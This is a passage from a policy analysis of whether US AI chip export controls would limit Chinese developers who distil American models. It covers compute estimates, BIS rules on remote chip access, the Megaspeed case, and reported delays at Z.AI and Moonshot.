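If 20 million people each ask the student for ten 1,000-token answers a day, it generates 200 billion tokens daily, as many as the developer copied. At 10% of the rated speed, this takes about 36,000 H200-hours a day, or 1,500 chips running continuously. One day of service would use more computing than the whole imitation run, and eight weeks would use as much as pre-training. The estimate excludes the computing needed to read users' questions and the spare chips needed for busy hours.

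This seems to strongly support Gastfriend's point about deployment. But the chips that serve a Chinese model don't have to be in China or belong to its developer. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from companies that Anthropic accused of copying. A developer that gives its model away leaves much of the serving to others, though it also gives up much of the income.

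Serving can also run on less advanced chips than training. Uren (2026) recounts in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia chips after a long delay. It now uses Huawei's chips to answer queries. According to the IAPS memo that followed Kratsios's, DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules did not allow it to buy.

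The table brings the estimates together. "The copier's chips" includes any that it rents abroad.

| Step | Whose chips do the work | H200-hours for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the teacher for 200 billion tokens | The provider's | Almost none for the copier |
| Cleaning the answers | The copier's or the provider's | Up to 9,000 |
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | The copier's, unless it starts from an open-weight model | 2 million |
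| Imitating 200 billion copied tokens | The copier's | 27,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 12.8 million attempts | The copier's, though the provider's can do the grading | 40,000 to 400,000 |
| Serving 20 million people a day | The copier's or another host's | 36,000 a day |

### Whether copying replaces chips or needs them

Moolenaar treats copied answers and chips as *substitutes*, like butter and margarine, where a shortage of one makes the other more valuable. A ban would then give Chinese developers more reason to copy. Gastfriend treats them as *complements*, like cars and petrol, where a shortage of one makes the other less valuable. A ban would then leave those developers with copied answers they cannot fully use.

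Lambert makes the best technical case for substitution, describing distillation as "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". A Chinese developer that cannot buy more chips can spend its money on an API instead. He thinks getting round a ban on using a model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. If he is right, export controls helped cause the copying that Gastfriend wants to use them against. In 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* made a broader version of the argument, suggesting that controls might be speeding up Chinese progress if DeepSeek's claims about its low costs were accurate.

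RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that developers look for efficiency whether or not they are short of chips, and that the leading American companies do so all the time. The same argument applies to copying. By Musk's account, xAI distilled OpenAI's models, although no export control had forced it to. Answers from American models are useful and cheap, so even a developer with plenty of chips has reason to take them. Allowing more chip sales would probably not end the copying.

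Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected, instead attributes Chinese developers' copying to a shortage of data. If he is right, a chip ban would do little to raise or lower the incentive to copy. His explanation fits the three companies that Anthropic named in February, which are all independent, but it fits Alibaba poorly because Alibaba can draw data from its own large businesses.

On the other side, the April IAPS memo argues that advanced chips let copiers "scale their activity and leverage the outputs they illicitly obtain". Copiers do need such chips to use the outputs, as the training estimates show, but not to scale up their activity if that activity is querying. CNAS words its claim more carefully, saying that export controls limit the computing power available to "absorb distilled outputs into ever more capable Chinese models" and to deploy those models widely. It does not say that the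 controls limit the extraction of outputs.

Both organisations also accept that copying replaces some computing, and IAPS said in March that API access lets copiers get round part of the export controls. The two readings are consistent because they apply to different steps. Copying substitutes for chips in producing answers, cleaning data, writing practice tasks and grading, since the provider's hardware can do that work. It complements chips in pre-training, reinforcement learning and the experiments that show which copied data help. Imitation also needs the copier's chips, but so few that a shortage would rarely prevent it.

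The steps that complement copying use more chip time than copying saves. Generating 200 billion tokens itself would take the example developer 36,000 H200-hours, or a few hundred thousand with a much bigger teacher. Avoiding that work is useful, but the saving is small beside 2 million hours of pre-training. The strongest objection is that this counts only the hours of direct work and leaves out the computing needed to develop a teacher that good. Epoch AI's estimate of a severalfold saving is meant to include this, because it compares how much computing developers need to reach a given performance with and without a teacher.

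Even a saving of that size does not protect a copier from a chip shortage. With a threefold saving, a company with 10% of its American rival's computing power performs as if it had 30%. If a ban then halves its computing power, it performs as if it had 15%, the same proportional loss it would have suffered without copying. To recover, it would have to raise its saving from threefold to sixfold, the most that Epoch AI could infer from Olmo 3.

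A ban would give the company a reason to copy, but perhaps not much more reason than it has now. Copying already costs so much less than training that a developer willing to break the rules would take about as many useful answers as it could get. The effect that worries Moolenaar would be strongest for companies that have not copied so far.

Reports from November 2026 give some idea of what happens when access to US models and advanced chips both become scarce. Z.AI missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because US companies had got better at preventing distillation, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said that new limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further, into 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot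 reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Moonshot still rents its training hardware abroad, and expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that hardware altogether.

Neither company seems able to make up for a loss of answers or chips with more of the other, which suggests that the two are not close substitutes. Z.AI has its own data centre running on Chinese chips, but it still felt the loss of its teacher models. Moonshot has teacher models and still expects to be delayed without foreign chips. This evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and Moonshot's delay is only a forecast, but it agrees with the arithmetic. These people also know more about the companies' training than most people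 debating it in Washington.

Better defences against copying would also make chips more important to a copier. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to rely more on open-weight models as teachers, which would remove the need for Claude or GPT. An account ban can't stop a copier who has downloaded the teacher, but he has to run it himself or pay someone else to, taking on the 36,000 hours or more of work that an American provider used to do. A chip ban cannot limit the collection of answers while an American company is answering the queries, but under those conditions it could limit both their collection and their use.

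## What an export ban would cover and what it would miss

A ban on chip exports to China would deny Chinese developers only the chips they would otherwise have imported legally. When Gastfriend wrote his letter in April 2026, the H200 was the best Nvidia chip that US rules allowed into China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that Nvidia had not sold any there and that Beijing was not letting Chinese firms buy them. Chinese developers were still training large models, using chips they already owned, rented abroad or obtained illegally. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how much of that supply a ban could cut off.

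### How a US chip control works

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether a chip falls under them depends mainly on a measure called *total processing performance*, or TPP. If a chip performs R trillion operations a second on numbers that are b bits long, then

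TPP = R × b

and the chip's rating is the highest result for any length of number. The H200 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Chips below that level may need one too if they have a high *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones.

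Nvidia has designed chips to fall just under these limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that also had very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had slower links. BIS dropped the condition about links in 2023, so the rule then covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second and has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. BIS had set no limit on memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100's.

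Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the threshold to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of places under an American arms embargo. China is on the list, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under *case-by-case* review, they weigh each application without presuming refusal. Neither standard is strictly a ban, but a presumption of denial usually has the same effect.

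These rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, and a seller could ship them straight to China. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, a foreign-made chip falls under US controls if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a buyer in Singapore who sends the chip on to China is making a *re-export*, which needs a licence just as a direct shipment would.

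### Which chips the request would have affected

Gastfriend's request to bar chips that could help with copying would, taken literally, cover almost any AI processor, because no chip is specific to copying. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed, but a thousand H20s could train the example student model on 200 billion copied tokens in about a week. Slower chips could do it in a few months. The request makes sense only as a ban on advanced AI chips generally, and the United States already kept most of those from China.

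| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Sold freely until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Licence needed since April 2025, available again from that summer |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence needed, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

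When US officials restricted the H20 in April 2025, they did not change the thresholds. They told Nvidia directly that a new licence requirement covered any chip with similar memory or link speeds. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it, so sales did not recover.

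The H200 followed a similar course. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions and Blackwell chips meet neither. The text in the Federal Register also sets conditions on each sale:

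- The seller must show that US customers are getting the chips they need, and that the order will not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over a network.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves.

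The volume limit is generous. A company that had shipped 200,000 H200s to American users could send 100,000 to China, and together those 100,000 chips could pre-train the example student model in 20 hours. The screening condition targets military and blacklisted users, so it would not stop Moonshot or MiniMax from training on copied answers.

In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This makes some sense as a way to keep a close count of the chips China received, but not as a way to limit the computing power of Chinese developers.

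The ban Gastfriend asked for in April would mainly have meant refusing licences for the H200, the H20 and a few comparable chips from other makers, since Blackwell chips were already off limits. Chinese companies were not receiving H200s, so a ban would not have taken any away from them in the short run. It would have mattered later if Beijing relented, and it might have made it harder for the administration to approve a weakened Blackwell chip next. These are good reasons to want a ban, but they concern future sales, and a ban would not have hindered the copying Kratsios had just described.

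### Subsidiaries, rented chips and smuggling

A Chinese company can avoid a ban on shipments to China by using chips in another country, for instance by setting up a subsidiary there to buy them. US rules have required a licence for such sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary operates, but for about a year exporters had reason to doubt that the requirement still applied.

The doubt began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to license AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, parts of which restated older requirements. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how this left the requirements for Chinese subsidiaries abroad unclear. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security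 (2026) said that the requirement for subsidiaries predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force. It added that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their activities.

Renting chips was easier because it was generally legal. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. The opinion was reasonable when cloud customers mostly ran websites and office software, but by 2026 it allowed Chinese developers to rent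 Blackwell chips even though it was illegal to send them the hardware.

Kratsios accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand, allegedly GB300s from the Blackwell generation. Whether this broke the rules depends on whether Moonshot bought or rented them. If Moonshot or a subsidiary bought them without a licence, somebody broke the rules. If a Thai company bought them for its own business and later rented them to Moonshot, that was probably legal at the time, though it undermined the purpose of the controls. Kratsios published no evidence showing which happened. A ban on shipments to China would not have applied in either case.

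Smuggling is already illegal, so a ban would not change its legal status. In a typical scheme, a buyer in a country where no export licence is needed orders servers, says they are for local use, and forwards them to China. Gastfriend's ban might have helped smugglers slightly, since companies that could no longer buy H200s lawfully would have had more reason to pay a premium for smuggled ones. The effect would have been small for Blackwell chips, which are much faster than H200s and which Chinese buyers already had no lawful way to import.

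Reports about DeepSeek's V4 model show how hard it is for outsiders to know how a developer got its chips. They conflict over how much DeepSeek relied on Huawei's chips and which Nvidia chips it also used. Uren's account of a return to Nvidia chips is consistent with reports cited by IAPS that there are Blackwells in China. But DeepSeek also had H800s from before the 2023 rule, and it could have rented newer chips abroad. If it used the old H800s, that would show only that early controls were too loose. If it rented Blackwells abroad, that would show a gap in the law. If it used Blackwells in China, they were almost certainly smuggled, and smuggling calls for investigators and inspections more than for another prohibition.

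### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS closed much of the gap for rented chips seven months after Gastfriend's letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The name on the rule is slightly misleading. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI, following an executive order.)

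**Data centres that serve Chinese companies.** The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule does not ban renting. BIS reviews applications case by case, and officials could let Chinese companies keep renting by approving the applications.

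Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The November rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Failing to ask questions is therefore a poor defence, though a seller whose customer skilfully deceived it may have a good one.

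A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 758 H200 chips or 333 B200 chips. That much computing power is enough for imitation training, but it would tightly limit a company that wants to build a very large model.

A developer could try to get round the threshold by renting a little capacity from each of many data centres. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked" data centres together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Connecting ten small centres to train one model might well make them linked. But much of the work does not need such a connection. Serving the example student's 20 million daily users takes about 1,500 H200s, which two unconnected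 centres could supply while each stayed just under the limit. A developer could also run separate experiments at separate centres.

**Later changes in use.** A data centre may have no Chinese customers when it receives chips but take some on later. US rules treat a change in what a chip is used for, within the same foreign country, as a *transfer* that can require a licence. BIS uses this to apply the licence requirement directly to the data centre's owner or operator, even one that had no part in the original export. BIS therefore doesn't have to call renting out a chip an export, which would contradict its 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley Rein reads the rule as substantially narrowing those opinions but not completely reversing them.

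Morrison Foerster also points out that companies cannot use the usual *de minimis* exception, which exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content from US controls. A restricted chip remains restricted even inside a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that plan to buy more American chips, but it may worry those that already have all the chips they want less. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute their liability for past rentals, especially since BIS told them in May that they could continue.

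**The exception for recommendations.** BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it does not see the same threat in them. Large Chinese internet companies run these systems on large numbers of chips. The same chips can train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model. To keep the exception from weakening the rule, BIS would need reliable ways to check what the chips are used for as well as who uses them.

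Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule applies whoever the data centre's customers are, so a buyer can no longer avoid review by hiding a Chinese client from the seller. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the details. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

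Smugglers can get around a list of countries by moving to one that isn't on it, but this takes time because they need buyers with plausible businesses and sites with enough electricity for the servers they claim to be installing. The new requirement also gives officials a record of large orders before the chips leave, whereas previously they had to look for many of those chips afterwards.

A Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips may design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. Since January 2025, BIS has told factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Without these rules, a ban on exports of finished American chips would encourage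 Chinese companies to order substitutes from the factories that supply Nvidia.

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category the rule created for AI model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Shipments already on their way when the November rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms if they meet certain conditions.

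The rule addresses copying only indirectly. BIS says it is meant to stop embargoed countries from using American computing power for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS also lists "algorithmic theft" as a threat, which could cover distillation. But the rule restricts users by nationality rather than conduct, so it would not stop a European company from copying Claude on rented chips.

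### Megaspeed and the limits of a blacklist

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that investigators suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US policymakers were scrutinising as a possible Chinese government asset. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts an earlier *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

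The Commerce Department therefore had its own reason to act quickly. Before the rule was published, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that it could help the department answer its critics. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing and said it wanted to correct inaccurate information.

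On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) identifies the six as Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Apex had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of copying Claude, but BIS gave the diversion of chips as its reason for the listings.

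The seven firms now need a licence for every item under US export rules, not only for AI chips, and their applications face a presumption of denial. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes this as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors, which is close to the practical effect. But BIS has not found that Megaspeed smuggled anything. According to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that quotes the official notice, the listing is based on a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion.

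Liang cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making the company the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. At an assumed but plausible price of $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy about 115,000 chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which is a different measure from imports. Neither figure separates the chips that went to China from those that stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent, and only the chips that went to China would be clear evidence of smuggling.

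The listing came 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the two departments' statement. Liang notes that a listed firm may struggle to get spare parts, so its servers could slowly become less reliable, but the listing does not recover any chips. New companies can also take over the trade. The licence requirement for the five countries probably protects better against that, because it does not depend on officials already knowing the buyer's name.

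### What is left for a ban to do

After the rule came out, Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. This is true of Blackwell chips but not of the H200. Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, evidently still regarded H200 licences as available on 2 December, when its *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) included withdrawing them in a scenario of tougher controls. The availability of licences does not show that any H200s have reached China since Lutnick's statement in April.

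The US policies on renting chips abroad and exporting them to China are now poorly matched. A Chinese developer that wants to rent 2,000 H200s in Malaysia needs its supplier to obtain a licence. It could instead ask Nvidia to apply for a licence to send 2,000 H200s to China. That application would also be reviewed case by case, and American officials would find it much harder to see how the developer used the chips there. This has mattered little so far because Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the chips. But Beijing formed that policy while its companies could rent better chips abroad, and it may reconsider if they lose that access.

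The ban Gastfriend asked for would therefore accomplish more now than in April, when Chinese developers were hardly using the route it would have closed and would still have been free to rent chips. It would now close the most obvious alternative to renting, but it still would not stop smuggling. Rhodium Group argues that neither a strict policy nor a permissive one can be coherent until Washington closes off smuggling and unregulated remote access. The history of the H200 supports this. For most of 2026 the administration argued over whether to sell China that chip, which dates from 2024, while Chinese developers could use newer ones in other countries.

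## Whether less access to chips slows Chinese developers

Gastfriend's fifth premise is that losing access to chips would slow Chinese developers at an acceptable cost. Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing this. From September, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models much harder to copy, and on 19 November BIS began to restrict the renting of US chips abroad. A week later, Reuters described how both changes were affecting particular Chinese companies.

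### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In the Reuters report that The Business Times carried on 26 November, a person familiar with the matter said Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new limits on computing could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

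Only the first of these delays has happened, and what the person said about chips is a forecast. The chip rule can hardly have caused the first delay. The rule was a week old, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to get a licence. A model due out in November would have needed most of its computing before then. The missed date is therefore evidence about the safeguards, but weak evidence, because the person said "partly" and very large models are often late for ordinary reasons.

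A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had already slowed its work, according to Constantin. This is easy to believe, because in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, up from the 3.4 million it had reported in February. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would at least double the time between its major models, delaying Kimi K4 from around January 2027 to the middle of that year. But it still has some overseas computing and is trying to rent more in Europe, where the November rule also applies. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

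All of these people were anonymous. An employee whose product is late may prefer to blame the US government, and a company that wants help from the Chinese government has reason to exaggerate its troubles. But admitting that it needs answers from American models is embarrassing for a Chinese developer, which makes that part of the account more credible.

Two larger companies have commented publicly on the rule. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba said the rule might affect its plans for data centres abroad. It also expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model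 development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Executives of listed companies sometimes blame weak results on a new regulation, but they do not usually volunteer bad news about their main source of growth.

The rule has also had effects before its February deadline, because suppliers would rather lose a sale than risk a penalty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Owners of data centres that had rented space to Chinese companies were reportedly trying to sell their hardware, and lenders had suspended financing for similar projects. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information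 and *The New York Times*.

Chinese developers were short of chips well before November. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, days after it released K3, because it could not serve them all (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations with users who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Both companies were short of chips for inference. This kind of shortage first reduces a developer's customers and income, and only later holds back its models.

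### How many months a shortage costs

A loss of computing power delays a developer by the time it needs to grow back to where it would have been. Suppose that its effective computing power, counting both new chips and better methods, normally grows by a factor g each year, and that a shortage divides it by c. If growth then continues at the old rate, the delay in years is

delay = ln(c) / ln(g)

If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, losing half of it sets the developer back six months. If it grows tenfold a year, the same loss sets the developer back less than four months. Faster growth shortens the delay, but each month of delay then covers more progress. A one-time loss causes a one-time delay, so the gap keeps widening only if the shortage also slows the growth of the developer's computing power.

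Rhodium Group estimates how large the loss might be under two policies. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms keep renting US chips, but through the largest American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The outcome in 2030 also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

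| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

According to Rhodium, strict enforcement would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from 6 times China's to 12 times. Comparing the two policies gives a slightly smaller effect, with Chinese firms having a twelfth of American computing power instead of a seventh, a loss of about 42%. At growth of fourfold to tenfold a year, that would delay them by three to five months. This figure is rough because the growth rates are assumptions and Rhodium's estimates cover whole countries. A company like Moonshot, which trains almost entirely on rented chips, would lose far more than the average.

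The strict scenario also goes much further than Gastfriend asked. Besides withdrawing the H200 licences, it includes two measures to deal with rented and smuggled chips, which a ban on exports to China does not cover. Rhodium thinks neither scenario is likely. It expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

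### The present gap between US and Chinese models

A delay of three to five months is large compared with the current gap. Epoch AI estimated that, from January 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. According to Parekh's summary of internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, researchers there thought the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

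Their nine-month figure has since been cited in the debate about chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links it in its headline to both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The original report, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, also discusses the two pressures together. But the researchers were estimating the effect of losing answers from American models, a month before BIS issued its rule. If they are right, the safeguards alone might delay Chinese developers by three to six months, about as much as strict enforcement of chip controls. Both together could cause a longer delay, though probably less than the sum of the two, because a developer without chips can make less use of the answers.

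Some observers doubt that there is much of a gap. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, another Rhodium report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rated China "at parity" in AI models with the G7 countries and their partners, but called the G7 side dominant in semiconductors. This looks like a serious problem for the fifth premise, because China's models had drawn level or nearly so even though the United States had restricted AI chips for almost four years and China was still far behind in making them.

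The main reply is that Chinese developers had American chips throughout those years. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all the computing power in the country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, estimated in October that chips rented in data centres abroad could supply about another third by the end of 2027 (ABC News). The record since 2022 shows that leaky controls did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. It is much weaker evidence of what working controls would do, so the reports from Moonshot matter more than their thin sourcing would otherwise justify.

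People also disagree about how much a delay of a few months matters. Rhodium traces this dispute to *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe that this process may soon give whoever leads it a decisive advantage, so a lead of several months at the right time could matter enormously. Anthropic's second reason is that it wants American developers to be able to slow down for safety, which it thinks is feasible only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees self-improvement as another normal step in the technology's development. In his view, a five-month delay is worth roughly five months of sales, and the United States should not give up much for it.

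### How much China can make for itself

Chinese companies can also replace American chips with Chinese ones, and Huawei is the largest supplier. In June Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the difference could reach seventeen times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, fell short of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The forecast for 2027 comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which attributes the gap to the manufacturing process. Huawei's main factory partner, SMIC, cannot make chips with a process finer than the one known as 7 nanometres, because the United States and its allies withhold the machines it would need.

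Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.9 million for the United States. Parekh gives a figure more favourable to Huawei, with Nvidia supplying "more than 25 times" as much computing power this year, which would put Huawei at up to 4% of Nvidia. These shares are small, but the absolute amount also matters to a Chinese developer. A B300 performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations a second as an H200, so even the lower estimate equals well over 120,000 H200s. In theory, those could pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in less than a day.

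In practice they would take much longer, if they managed it at all. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has to divide its output among all the Chinese companies that want to train or serve models. But Chinese suppliers are growing. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) forecasts that Huawei will earn about $12 billion from chips this year, 60% more than in 2025. Alibaba released a chip in September that its chief executive called the most powerful in China, and Z.AI has started to run a data centre on Chinese chips. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Three days before the Reuters report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

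### The case against a ban

Nvidia leads the opposition. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). He compared it to what happened to the American telecommunications industry, which he thinks US policy drove out of most of the world (Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, defended the sale of the H20 in 2025 on similar grounds, arguing that refusing to sell it would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. ARI, Anthropic and many former national security officials, including Feith, take the other side.

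Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips. Anthropic competes with the companies that a ban would hurt, and it needs many chips itself. ARI sells neither chips nor models, but it was already campaigning for these controls before it made copying part of its case. Former officials such as Feith helped make the policy they now defend. These interests don't show who is right, and the arguments can be judged without them.

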